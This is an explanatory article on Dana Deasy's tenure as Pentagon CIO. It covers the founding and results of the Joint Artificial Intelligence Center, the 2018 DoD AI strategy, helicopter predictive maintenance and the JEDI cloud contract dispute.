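# Dana Deasy and the Pentagon's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2021

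## Who is Dana Deasy, and why was the Pentagon's AI work placed under its Chief Information Officer?

Dana Deasy is a technology executive who served as Chief Information Officer (CIO) of the US Department of Defense (DoD) from May 2018 to January 2021. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The CIO is the Secretary of Defense's main adviser on information technology, cybersecurity and communications. Deasy had held the post for about seven weeks when Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered him to set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office to speed up and coordinate the military's use of AI. That month, the department also sent Congress its first AI strategy. Deasy, who was new to government, thus became responsible for getting AI into service across the whole department.

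### Career

Before joining the Pentagon, Deasy ran computer systems for very large companies. Early in his career, he held posts at Rockwell's Space Systems Division, including director of information management for the space shuttle program. He was later CIO of General Motors North America, Tyco International, Siemens Americas and BP. His last corporate post before the Pentagon was global CIO of JPMorgan Chase, where he managed a budget of more than $9 billion and over 40,000 technologists, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' official biography, *Dana Deasy*.

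Deasy had never served in the military or worked in government. AFCEA's *New DOD CIO Dana Deasy Looks to the Mission*, which covered a conference on May 17, 2018, eight days after he started the job, recounted that he had retired from the bank and was hiking in North Carolina when the White House called. At the conference, he talked about cloud computing more than any other priority. He listed AI with big data and machine learning, among "all the things you would expect me to say". He also warned companies that he would have limited interest in any pitch unconnected to the National Defense Strategy, the department's 2018 statement of priorities.

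Deasy later returned to industry as Boeing's chief information digital officer, effective December 31, 2024, reporting to chief executive Kelly Ortberg (Boeing, 2025). The job covers AI, data and security, according to Boeing's *Executive Biography of Honorable Dana Deasy*. Boeing still listed him in the role in May 2026.

### What the CIO could do

Deasy described the job of Pentagon Chief Information Officer (CIO) in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Dana Deasy* (2019), his written answers for a confirmation hearing. The CIO sets standards for information technology and cybersecurity and certifies other offices' technology budgets. Congress provided for the budget power in Section 909 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018. The CIO reviews what the military services and agencies plan to spend on technology and judges whether it is adequate.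 Deasy considered the ability to withhold certification one of his most effective tools, because years of deferred upgrades had left the department with systems that looked too risky for a conflict with China or Russia.

He first used the power on the fiscal 2020 budget, which put an additional $268 million into the JAIC and $242 million into cybersecurity. It is hard to judge how much of this was the CIO's doing. The senators had asked whether other offices changed their proposals to suit his priorities, and Deasy listed the increases but gave no example of an office that had revised its plans under pressure.

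The CIO's authority also had firm limits. A separate under secretary ran the system through which the department buys its equipment. The military services kept responsibility for their own AI research and training, and for putting AI into their weapons. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nominations* (2019), Senator Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, recalled that critics had often called the CIO function "weak and ineffective", and that this had marginalized it. Reed hoped that choosing someone of Deasy's stature marked a change, and noted that the Secretary of Defense had by then given him responsibility for AI, cloud computing, networks, data strategy and cybersecurity.

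That hearing took place on October 29, 2019, when Deasy had been in office for almost a year and a half. The post had begun to require Senate confirmation only after he took it. The law allowed him to stay on without a vote, but James Inhofe, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, explained that the President wanted him confirmed. Deasy told the committee that he expected confirmation to bring no new duties. The Senate confirmed him in December 2019, according to the Department of Defense's *Dana Deasy*, and he served until January 20, 2021.

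### The Pentagon's AI work in mid-2018

The National Defense Strategy had put competition with China and Russia ahead of counter-terrorism, partly because of AI. Deasy (2018), in *Statement by Dana Deasy Department of Defense Chief Information Officer*, quoted the strategy's forecast that advances in the technology "will change society and ultimately the character of war". The department had many AI projects but no office to coordinate them. Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported that Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, put the number of projects with some AI in them at 592.

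The best known was Project Maven. Bob Work, then deputy secretary, founded it in April 2017 because he thought the department had taken only tentative steps with AI and needed to move much faster. Under the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), the team's first task was to help analysts with the video drones were recording in the campaign against ISIS. The team would organize data labeling, buy or build computer-vision algorithms to detect and classify objects and alert an analyst to them, find the computing power, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The under secretary for intelligence oversaw the work, not the CIO or the research chief, and the team reported directly to Work every month.

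Google worked on Maven until its employees objected, with more than 3,000 signing an open letter against building "warfare technology". According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO*, they worried that the military could use Google's video analysis to choose targets for lethal drone strikes. Work replied that the same analysis could save lives by stopping attacks or preventing strikes that would hit bystanders. Google still decided to withdraw, though it had expected the work to grow from an initial $9 million contract to $250 million. Maven gave the Pentagon a working model for AI projects, but after Google's withdrawal it was unclear which companies would help with the next ones.

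The idea of a central AI office predated the quarrel. In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied research in AI and machine learning, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. On April 12, 2018, before Deasy arrived, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis confirmed that the department was considering one.

### The memo of June 27, 2018

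Shanahan's memo ordered the creation of the JAIC. Its director would report directly to Deasy, MeriTalk noted. Shanahan gave the center four tasks, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts: run large AI projects on urgent problems that the services share, build a common foundation of data and tools, work with industry and other partners, and help develop standards for AI. Deasy had 30 days to submit a list of first projects, a plan for funding them in fiscal 2018 and 2019, and his staffing needs. Those projects had to start within 90 days. Shanahan wanted Maven on the list and intended to move it into the JAIC, which Military Times saw as a possible attempt to keep it going without Google.

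The deadline fell in the last days of the fiscal year. Breaking Defense pointed out that moving money between accounts for 2018 might need congressional approval, and that money for 2019 would mean changing spending bills already in Congress. Work welcomed the center but called its initial funding "quite modest" and wished it had come sooner.

Mattis had already said that a center was likely, so part of the news was who would run it. Griffin had looked like the natural candidate. He had given Congress the count of AI projects and had said publicly that the JAIC would include parts of the intelligence community (Doubleday, 2018, *Deasy directed to establish Pentagon's Joint AI Center*). Breaking Defense described him as "a far more prominent proponent of AI" than Deasy. Shanahan's memo left Griffin to continue promoting new AI technologies but gave him no defined role in the center. Larry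 Lewis, an AI specialist at the research organization CNA, thought the Pentagon would have to work out Griffin's role over time.

Neither Breaking Defense nor Inside Government Contracts reported a reason from Shanahan for choosing the CIO. He may have done so because the work involved shared data, common tools and technical standards, which were close to what the CIO's office already handled. Deasy was also managing JEDI, the department's planned cloud contract, and in December 2018 he told a House subcommittee that adopting AI and adopting cloud computing were "mutually dependent undertakings". The Defense Innovation Board had asked for a body to advance applied research, which sounds closer to Griffin's job. Shanahan kept the board's idea of a central office but shifted its emphasis to delivery.

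Deasy said that Griffin was responsible for research and the CIO for fielding, meaning getting finished technology to the people who use it. Griffin's side, which included the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), would look for the next wave of AI, while the JAIC would concentrate on AI that could be used soon. Researchers would tell the JAIC about new techniques, and the JAIC would send back data and users' complaints and suggestions. Deasy told the subcommittee that he and Griffin shared this vision. A year later he wrote to the senators that few military technologies have one organization in charge from research to upkeep, and that this divided model had "proven effective" for AI and 5G.

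The division of responsibilities was less clear than that. Congress had required the department to name a senior official for AI, and the deputy secretary chose the JAIC's director, whose duties in that role covered AI policy, development and operational use. This gave one of Deasy's subordinates a mandate wider than fielding. In the same set of answers, Deasy told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the department was still assessing whether that division suited the new role.

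Later leaders changed the reporting line twice. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) reports that the JAIC's successor first answered directly to the deputy secretary and then, from August 2025, to the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Griffin had held. The stated aim of the second move was to put AI strategy, development and implementation under one official. That was roughly the argument for placing the JAIC under Griffin, which Shanahan had passed over in 2018.

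### The 2018 AI strategy

The strategy went to Congress in June 2018 as an annex to the National Defense Strategy. Patrick Shanahan approved the classified text that month, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019), and the department issued an unclassified summary on February 12, 2019. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI the day before. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) noted the Pentagon's stark language about China, which Trump's order had not named. In the summary, the Department of Defense argued that Chinese and Russian military spending on AI threatened to erode American advantages and destabilize the international order. The department warned that without AI it would be left with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people".

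The first of the plan's five pillars is delivering AI for key missions. The department's examples were analyzing imagery, warning operators of aircraft and vehicles about hidden dangers, predicting which parts will fail, and cutting repetitive office work. It gave priority to systems that relieve people of tedious tasks. Prototypes for predicting maintenance needs were already in progress for aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35 and for the Bradley Fighting Vehicle.

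The next pillar is a common foundation of shared data, reusable tools, standards and cloud services. The department reasoned that the best uses of AI would probably come from troops experimenting far from headquarters, who could do so only if a central office supplied the data and computing. This pillar fits a CIO's office better than any of the others. It is also the only one without its own chapter in the detailed half of the summary, where the department instead made it part of the JAIC's job.

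The department planned to train its workforce in AI, from junior staff to senior leaders, and to hire specialists faster. It also wanted a culture that rewards "failing quickly, early, and on a small scale", a difficult change for a military bureaucracy. The fourth pillar was partnerships. Universities would get longer-term research money, companies would get a single portal and less paperwork, and the department would contribute to open-source projects. It also proposed working with industry and academia on wildfires, hurricanes and earthquakes, which engineers who had objected to Maven might find easier to accept.

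The last pillar is military ethics and AI safety. The department promised to write principles for AI in defense after consulting outside experts, and to fund research into systems that are harder to fool, have fewer accidents and can explain their outputs. A 2012 directive already required autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

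The public version gives no budget or timetable for any pillar, so it works better as a statement of direction than as an auditable plan. Its clearest institutional commitment was to the JAIC. In the National Security Institute's *NSI Experts Weigh In* (2019), Bryson Bort, a cybersecurity executive, wrote that the strategy cemented the center's role as the driver of AI across the services.

### How much of this was Deasy's work

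In a prepared statement to the senators, Deasy (2019) listed "We wrote an AI Strategy" among the achievements of the CIO's office since May 2018. That claim is hard to accept without qualification, because he took up the post around May 9 and Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan approved the classified text in June. A document meant to commit the whole department would normally take longer than seven weeks, so much of the work was probably under way before he arrived. Deasy's staff may well have drafted parts of it, and he may have shaped the final version, but none of these accounts identifies who wrote it. In earlier testimony, he had said only that "the Department" had submitted the strategy, in parallel with the order to found the JAIC. Jack Shanahan (a different Shanahan), the Air Force general who became the JAIC's first director, described it the same way in Department of Defense testimony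 in March 2019.

Deasy's connection to the public summary is closer. His December 2018 testimony shares whole sentences with the summary released two months later, including the opening lines about AI changing industries and the future battlefield. Either his office helped write the summary or both texts drew on the classified original. Deasy and Jack Shanahan also held a roundtable at the Pentagon on the day the summary was released. Deasy was more clearly responsible for choosing the first projects, building up the center and defending its budget after the order of June 27.

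## What was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center built to do, and what became of it?

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) ran its own projects to get AI into use quickly and tried to make the rest of the Department of Defense (DoD) share data, tools and standards. By mid-2020 it had a few tools in use, but the sharing had barely begun, partly because the center had little power over the military services. It left the Chief Information Officer's control in 2021 and merged in 2022 into a larger office, which has been called the Super Intelligence Office since November 2026.

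### The design

Deasy (2018), in *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, explained the plan to a House Armed Services subcommittee on December 11, 2018. He compared the center to a startup and announced that it was "up and running, and open for business". It would take each project through five steps:

1. **Choose a problem.** The JAIC would work with the services to find problems that AI might solve and decide which came first.
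2. **Prototype.** A team drawn from several specialties would build a first version, often with a company or university.
3. **Integrate.** The team would fit the prototype into the systems and routines that troops already used.
4. **Scale.** If the tool worked, the JAIC would help other units and services adopt it.
5. **Support.** The center would keep helping its users to assess, maintain and improve it.

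Much of this came from Project Maven, the drone-video project, which had already produced templates for buying and testing AI. Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven, took charge of the JAIC around the start of 2019. Shanahan (2019) told senators in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that the center needed "early, demonstrable wins" before it could spread AI more widely.

Deasy sorted the projects by who owned the problem. A National Mission Initiative dealt with an urgent problem that several services shared and could solve only together. The JAIC would normally lead it, using its own staff and specialists on rotation from elsewhere in the department. A Component Mission Initiative belonged to a single service or agency, which would run the work while the JAIC supplied tools, cloud computing and advice. Shanahan later included funding in this support. He expected these smaller projects to multiply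 in fiscal 2020 and mentioned early talks about suicide prevention, preventive medicine and war planning.

Every project could draw on the common foundation promised in the AI strategy, and the national projects would also help build it. For example, a team studying helicopter engines might develop a method for cleaning up repair records, which a team studying trucks could later use. Deasy wanted the early projects to produce reusable work like this as well as something useful to troops, because the department could not keep starting from nothing.

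### The $15 million rule

Deasy told the subcommittee that the JAIC would coordinate all of the department's AI projects above $15 million. Shanahan specified that this meant $15 million a year. For these projects, the center would start to ensure that teams used common tools, managed their data well, tested rigorously and followed shared technical standards.

Deasy was explicit that the JAIC would control neither the funding for these projects nor how the services carried them out. He expected the center to take a greater role in other offices' AI programs over time, "when properly resourced".

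The rule therefore gave the JAIC a reason to join discussions of the services' AI projects but no obvious way to prevail in a disagreement. As CIO, Deasy could refuse to certify a service's technology budget, but that was a blunt way to change one AI project. The rule also did not cover projects below the threshold, however many there were.

### The first projects

Deasy named four early initiatives. Perception would help analysts review surveillance imagery faster and more accurately, and he planned to include Maven's work in it. The disaster relief project would shorten the time needed to search an area and send help after events such as hurricanes and wildfires. Cyber Sensemaking would detect skilled intruders on the department's networks. Predictive maintenance would forecast faults in aircraft and vehicles, starting with H-60 helicopters such as the Black Hawk.

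The helicopter project best shows how the five steps worked in practice, because both the model's builders and its users wrote about the project.

### The helicopter example

Mechanics traditionally repair a part after it breaks or service it on a fixed schedule. With predictive maintenance, they use sensor readings and past records to spot a part that is about to fail. Deasy gave three reasons for starting with the H-60: there was enough data to train algorithms, the department could define the return on its investment, and Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had told the services to have more of their equipment ready for use.

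The exact problem came from the helicopters' users, the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, which flies special forces and had been collecting its maintenance data in one place since 2011. Slusser wrote in *The Power of Data Analytics in Aviation Sustainment* that the regiment brought live data to the project's opening meeting. One engine model ranked first in the MH-60M fleet for cost, effect on missions and maintenance work. The JAIC decided to begin with that engine's "hot starts", in which it overheats while starting up and the crew has to shut it down. Hot starts matter because a crew that switches off its engines during a mission needs to know that they will start again.

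Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the prototype, called the Engine Health Model. They trained it on flight-recorder data, including engine temperatures, pressures and speeds, to find combinations of readings that preceded engine trouble. The model estimates the probability of a hot start. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021), the aim was to identify engines that could fail within a few flight hours.

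Deasy's point about data was only half right. The regiment had plenty of data, but very little of it came from engines about to fail, because its mechanics looked after the helicopters so well. The researchers partly made up for this by building the physics of the engine into their models. Mechanics also often logged faults in the repair records under vague or wrong codes, so the regiment wrote software that read their free-text notes and corrected the codes.

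The regiment's programmers packaged the model and put it on their network. They also built a laptop kit for places with poor connections. A user could plug it into the aircraft, download the flight data, run the model and see the predictions on the spot.

Reports varied on how well the maintenance project worked. In February 2019 an unnamed Special Operations source told Breaking Defense that the first algorithm was almost finished (*Fix It Before It Breaks*, 2019). That October, Deasy called the initial results "promising" in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee but gave no figures. In May 2020 the JAIC asked outsiders for ideas after running into difficulties with the project (Nextgov, *Pentagon Wants Better Data For Its Predictive Aircraft Maintenance AI*, 2020).

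The most favorable account came from the JAIC itself, which reported in *Mission Ready* in July 2020 that the regiment was using the model to plan maintenance and to keep unhealthy engines off critical or remote missions. Slusser, who worked in Army special operations aviation, was more cautious and wrote that the regiment was still "working to operationalize" the model. Neither he nor the JAIC reported how many hot starts the model had caught, how many false alarms it had raised or how much money it had saved, although Deasy had chosen the project partly because its return would be measurable.

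The JAIC's part of the project ended in September 2020, and Carnegie Mellon continued the research under the Army's AI Task Force. The department was slow to adopt predictive maintenance more widely. Its Inspector General later found that it had not fully implemented the technique on any weapon system, as DefenseScoop's *Watchdog* reported. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Military Readiness* (2022) that although the department had told the services 20 years earlier to adopt the technique, they had made limited progress until recently and lacked firm plans for expanding it.

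The Army did tell GAO that predictive maintenance on the UH-60, which belongs to the same family of helicopters, had avoided $215 million in costs over six years, according to Military Times' *US Army turns to predictive maintenance to cut mishaps* (2023). Those six years must have begun before the JAIC existed, so the figure is poor evidence that the center's own work saved money.

### Hours saved and money added

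Deasy's only numerical claim about results in those October 2019 answers concerned paperwork. The JAIC had designed a tool that checked whether certain DoD forms complied with the rules, and staff were already using it. The department's Chief Management Officer estimated that it would save tens of thousands of hours of work, but Deasy did not say over what period. A saving of 50,000 hours would equal roughly a year's work for 25 people, which is useful for one small tool but far smaller than a change in how the military fights.

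The $268 million added for the JAIC in the fiscal 2020 budget request was good evidence that the department's leaders supported the center, but it did not show whether the center's tools worked.

### What outside reviewers found

In December 2018 the JAIC commissioned the RAND Corporation, a research organization, to help with a congressionally mandated study of the department's AI work. In the resulting report, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) found that the department's AI strategy had no baselines or metrics for judging progress, and that its data was often missing or hard to use. They also found that existing testing methods could not ensure that AI systems were safe, and that the JAIC lacked the authority, resources and visibility to spread AI across the department. Breaking Defense (2019) quoted RAND's warning that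 the mismatch between the center's duties and its powers made it "exceedingly difficult for the JAIC to succeed".

Tarraf and colleagues recommended a five-year plan with measurable goals, regular reviews of all AI spending and a testing budget for every AI project. As a rule of thumb, they expected investments made in 2019 to lead to large-scale use within five years for office tasks, in five to ten years for most work like Maven's, and after more than ten years for most AI in weapons. By that standard, nobody could reasonably have expected the JAIC to transform the military by 2020. A way of measuring progress was a more reasonable expectation, but the strategy did not provide one.

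Deasy accepted the criticism in general terms. In a statement reported by MeriTalk, he called the study "a thorough and thoughtful critique" and described fielding AI as a "multi-generational task".

The next review, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020), examined what the JAIC had done by March 2020 to set common rules for AI. The auditors credited the center with hiring staff, starting projects and adopting ethical principles. But the department still had no standard definition of AI, although Congress had wanted one by August 2019. The JAIC had taken no steps toward the central store of data and tools that the strategy required, and could not tell the auditors when it would have one. It was also going to miss a March 2020 deadline for its governance framework.

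These gaps weakened the $15 million rule, because the JAIC could not coordinate large AI projects without knowing which projects counted as AI. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager told the auditors that a missile project was an AI project, but the project's manager said it was not. In April 2019 the auditors asked 23 parts of the department for lists of their AI projects. They compared the replies with an older list from the Pentagon's cost-analysis office and found that the older list included projects that had already ended.

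JAIC officials blamed the delay on their lack of authority. They argued that they could not coordinate other offices' work until October 2019, when the deputy secretary named the center's director as the senior official for AI. They had also needed to build a staff. The center's first 27 positions had gone to people on loan for up to six months, and the constant turnover made it hard to get work done. This is a fair explanation for some of the delay, but it is less convincing for the shared store of data and tools, since Deasy had made the common foundation central to his plan in 2018.

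The auditors also found basic security failures at four DoD components and two contractors working on AI. Some did not consistently enforce strong passwords, scan for viruses or lock inactive systems. The auditors asked the services and the offices overseeing the contractors, not the JAIC, to fix these problems.

Deasy replied on the JAIC director's behalf. He agreed to create the central store, write procedures on law and privacy, and review the department's AI projects regularly, starting in mid-2020. He complained that the auditors had not fully reflected the past year's work, which included an implementation plan, a steering group of senior officials and nine subcommittees.

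Deasy and the auditors disagreed most about the definition of AI. Deasy wrote that the steering group had agreed to use the one in the 2018 strategy, but he also cited RAND's view that a single definition for the whole department would probably be neither feasible nor helpful. The auditors answered that nobody had told the rest of the department about the decision, and they left the matter unresolved. They had the stronger case, because even an imperfect definition can help officials count projects, but only if they know about it.

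Deasy and the auditors also disagreed about a guide to which AI information should be secret. He wanted it to cover only data that the JAIC produced or modified. The auditors pointed out that Congress had asked for guidance on all of the department's AI work.

### Out of the CIO's office

Shanahan retired in mid-2020. Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's chief technology officer, served as acting director until Marine Corps Lieutenant General Michael Groen took over that October.

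The JAIC had reported to Deasy as CIO while he built it, but Congress then placed it under the deputy secretary in the fiscal 2021 defense act, which became law on January 1, 2021. Deasy left office less than three weeks later. The new reporting line addressed the weakness that RAND had identified, since the deputy secretary can settle disputes between the services that the CIO usually cannot.

In late 2021 the department combined the JAIC, the chief data officer's staff, the Defense Digital Service and other programs into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), according to MeriTalk. The department wanted one organization to oversee data and AI and speed up both. The new office became fully operational in 2022. MeriTalk listed Maven separately from the JAIC among the CDAO's parts, which suggests that the 2018 plan to move Maven into the JAIC was never completed.

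Some of the JAIC's difficulties continued under its successor, the CDAO. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General announced that the CDAO was late in producing AI policy and a plan to carry out the department's newer AI strategy. The CDAO had more authority than the JAIC had for most of its existence, so weak authority cannot have been the only problem.

When the CDAO moved under the research and engineering chief in August 2025, a defense official told MeriTalk that the change would help deliver AI "from laboratory to battlefield" without adding layers of review. The office had already lost many senior leaders and technical staff that year.

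Cameron Stanley became head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in January 2026, as Host (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley Starts as DOW's Chief Digital and AI Officer*. He had most recently worked on national security at Amazon Web Services, according to the office's *Leadership* page. The department also grouped the CDAO with DARPA and other technology offices under its chief technology officer, the under secretary for research and engineering. It hoped to give companies a clearer route into the Pentagon, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*.

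Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted speed above all, and he gave Stanley's team 30 days to define measures of how fast the department was deploying AI in its most important projects. The team would then report at least monthly, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. RAND had complained in 2019 that the department had no metrics for AI. The new measures would fill part of that gap, but deployment speed does not indicate how well a tool works.

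On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name did not reflect a technical breakthrough. Stanley remained in charge, and the office promised that existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption.

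It also removed most of its leaders' names from its website, leaving only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and intelligence. Savan Kong, a former DoD official, told Vincent that who runs a program like Maven "isn't a minor detail".

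## Why did Deasy argue that military AI depended on cloud computing and data?

Deasy argued that the Department of Defense could not spread AI across the military while its data and computing were scattered among thousands of separate systems, so he wanted a shared commercial cloud first. He planned to provide it mainly through the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion that the department awarded to Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, a court halted the work, and the department cancelled the contract in July 2021. Deasy was right that scattered data held AI back, but the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) built several tools without JEDI.

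### The argument

A machine-learning model learns patterns from examples, so its builders need many of them, in a form they can combine. They also need a lot of computing power to train the model, and a way to send it to users and collect new data from them. A cloud provider rents out storage and computing power over a network, which lets developers in different places work with the same data and tools.

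The department was poorly equipped for this. Its *DoD Digital Modernization Strategy* (2019) counted roughly ten thousand operational systems and thousands of data centers. The department also had many clouds, but Deasy told the Senate Armed Services Committee on October 29, 2019 that these had developed in "very disparate, siloed manners".

Deasy illustrated the problem with a visit he had made to Afghanistan about two months earlier. He had watched an operator use one system to learn about an adversary on the screen, another to decide what to do, and a third to see where American assets were on the ground. This convinced him that the department was right to build a cloud that brought its data together and delivered it to the troops.

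The visit is good evidence that separate systems slow people down, but weaker evidence that the department needed a new cloud, because it could also have connected the three systems through common data formats. Without such formats, moving everything to one cloud might only have put three sets of mismatched records in the same place.

### Was cloud really the first priority?

Deasy's office produced the Digital Modernization Strategy, which brought together cloud, AI, cybersecurity, and command, control and communications. The department released it on July 12, 2019, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Digital Strategy Focuses on Well Discussed Themes*. Deasy told the senators that cloud came first among the four because everything else "rides on top of" it.

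The document does not rank cloud consistently. Cloud comes first in the foreword by David Norquist, who was then performing the deputy secretary's duties, but third in the executive summary's list of the CIO's priorities, where cybersecurity comes first. In a speech reported by U.S. Central Command, Deasy listed the four areas in order of integration, starting with cloud, but also urged the department to "place cyber security first". This helps explain the difference, since cloud was the first thing to build but not necessarily the most important.

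Deasy later put more emphasis on data. In September 2020, he told an AI conference that the department could not deliver AI at scale without cloud computing, cybersecurity and a strategic approach to its data (Vergun, 2020, *Delivering AI to Warfighters Is Strategic Imperative*).

### The four obstacles

In October 2019 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Deasy in writing what stood in the way of the department's AI programs. He named talent, data, culture and budgeting. Many AI specialists preferred the pay and working conditions at private companies. Machine learning needed vast amounts of high-quality data, so military organizations had to share theirs widely. The cultural problem included slow security approvals, which suited software that seldom changed better than AI tools that needed constant updates. Budgets were too rigid for a technology that developed through repeated trial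 and error.

Deasy did not include cloud computing on this list. A shared cloud could make data easier to store and share, and might speed up some security approvals, but it would not raise salaries or change how Congress funds the military. But he called moving to the cloud "essential" for new AI tools elsewhere in the same answers, and he named the failure to deliver an enterprise cloud as the biggest missed opportunity of his time in office. Both positions can be true if cloud was necessary for large-scale AI but far from sufficient.

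Deasy had also set no timetable for moving the department's data to the cloud. New software would be ready for the cloud from the start, but whether to move an older system would depend on its expected life, the cost and the technical difficulty. Some of the older data that AI teams wanted could have stayed where it was. He planned to judge success at first by spending on cloud services and by the time and cost of migration, and later to develop measures of how well the cloud served troops.

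### What JEDI was supposed to provide

On July 26, 2018, the department asked companies for bids. The winner would supply storage, computing and software for ten years if the department used every option to extend the contract, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020). The department could spend up to $10 billion under the contract but did not commit to spending that much.

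The department chose to hire only one company. Its contracting officer expected better prices and terms from a single contract, and judged that the cost of managing several would outweigh the benefits. Oracle and IBM filed protests before the award.

JEDI would hold unclassified, secret and top secret data, keeping each level separate while letting authorized users work across them. It would also reach troops in the field, at what is called the tactical edge, where connections are often weak or interrupted. Deasy considered this combination unique among the department's clouds.

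He had inherited the project. In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he said his role was to review it from a private-sector perspective, advise the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, and keep Congress informed. He particularly stressed "commercial parity", a requirement that the provider give the department any improvement it released to commercial customers. This was sensible for AI because a fixed set of tools could be out of date long before a ten-year contract ended.

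### Would one cloud be an easier target?

At the hearing before the Senate Armed Services Committee, four days after the award to Microsoft, two senators asked Deasy about the danger of concentrating data. Mazie Hirono asked about the risk of keeping all three levels of data in one system with one provider. Deasy replied that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped write the requirements for separating and protecting the data, and that the NSA would run repeated penetration tests, trying to break in as an adversary would.

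Hirono took this as an assurance that the department had "pretty much eliminated" the vulnerability, which was more than Deasy had claimed. Penetration tests cannot prove that no weaknesses remain.

Angus King argued that attackers had failed to disrupt the 2018 elections partly because state and local officials ran so many separate voting systems. He said a successful attack on a single military cloud would be "a bonanza for the adversary". Deasy answered that the department was not putting all its data in one cloud and had awarded ten cloud contracts in the previous two years. He also thought the existing patchwork had created more vulnerabilities, and that Cyber Command and the NSA could better protect an integrated system.

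Deasy had a reasonable case that a break-in would be less likely with one well-run system, since defenders can monitor and repair it more easily than many neglected ones. King was asking mainly about the damage if a break-in happened anyway. Separating the classification levels would help contain that damage, but an intruder might still find a great deal of data within one level.

### "A single cloud"

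Earlier that morning, Deasy had told Senator Mike Rounds that the department was right to be "putting in a single cloud" for its unclassified, secret and top secret data. When King asked whether a single cloud was the purpose of JEDI, Deasy replied, "That has never been the purpose of JEDI."

Most of the contradiction disappears if Deasy meant one cloud covering all three classification levels, not the department's only cloud. He had already drawn this distinction before his exchange with King. In written testimony from January 2019, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Enterprise-Wide Cybersecurity Policies and Architecture* (2020), he presented JEDI as one of the main elements of the cloud strategy, alongside a separate contract for office software. A month later, according to Edwards (2019) in *Dana Deasy Talks DoD's Cloud, Cyber, AI Strategies at House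 Hearing*, he told a House subcommittee that the department would "remain a multicloud environment". In his written answers for the October hearing, he also raised the possibility of another contract for unclassified services.

Federal Times' *How the Pentagon still struggles to explain its massive cloud contract* (2019) called this a basic point that Pentagon officials had struggled to make clear throughout the process.

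Even so, the distinction does not fully answer King. JEDI could help an operator like the one in Afghanistan only if it held the data from all three systems or connected to them. Moving more combat data into JEDI would make it more useful, but would also make a successful attack more damaging.

### Deasy's testimony on White House influence

President Trump had often criticized Amazon and its founder, Jeff Bezos, who also owned *The Washington Post*. Amazon had been widely expected to win JEDI. King cited a report that Trump had told Defense Secretary Jim Mattis in 2018 to "screw Amazon" out of the chance to bid. Senator Jack Reed asked Deasy how the department had kept politics out of the competition.

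Deasy told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon had recruited about 50 civil servants with expertise in cloud computing as evaluators, kept their names secret, and divided them into teams that could not see one another's work. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody from the White House had contacted them. King asked for a categorical assurance that neither the President nor the White House had influenced the outcome. Deasy replied that he was "very confident" that no outsider had influenced the evaluators. Federal Times pointed out that he did not deny that the White House had pressured other senior officials.

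Deasy also gave two different accounts of what he had told his superiors. He assured Reed that he had never given the Secretary or Deputy Secretary proprietary information about the bids, nor "divulged, when we got to the conclusion, who the awardee was". But he told King that once the evaluators had brought him their final decision and he had asked some questions, his only role was to "inform the Deputy and inform the Secretary of the decision taken".

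Deasy may have meant that he told them a decision had been made without naming the company, or he may have been describing different stages of the process. He offered neither explanation. When the chairman invited the witnesses to add to their testimony at the end of the hearing, Deasy only thanked the committee, and he is not known to have clarified the point later. The point matters because Defense Secretary Mark Esper had recently recused himself from choosing the vendor and left Norquist, by then the deputy secretary, in charge.

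Deasy's statement that the evaluators had stayed anonymous was no longer true when he made it. The DoD Office of Inspector General later found that, on the day of the award, contracting staff had sent both Amazon and Microsoft reports that named the evaluators. A department lawyer had advised this without consulting the CIO's office, so Deasy may well not have known.

### What the Inspector General found

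The Inspector General's report came out in April 2020. After more than 80 interviews, the investigators concluded that the department could lawfully choose a single vendor, that its requirements were reasonable and that it had followed the rules in evaluating the bids. They did not judge whether Microsoft's bid was better than Amazon's.

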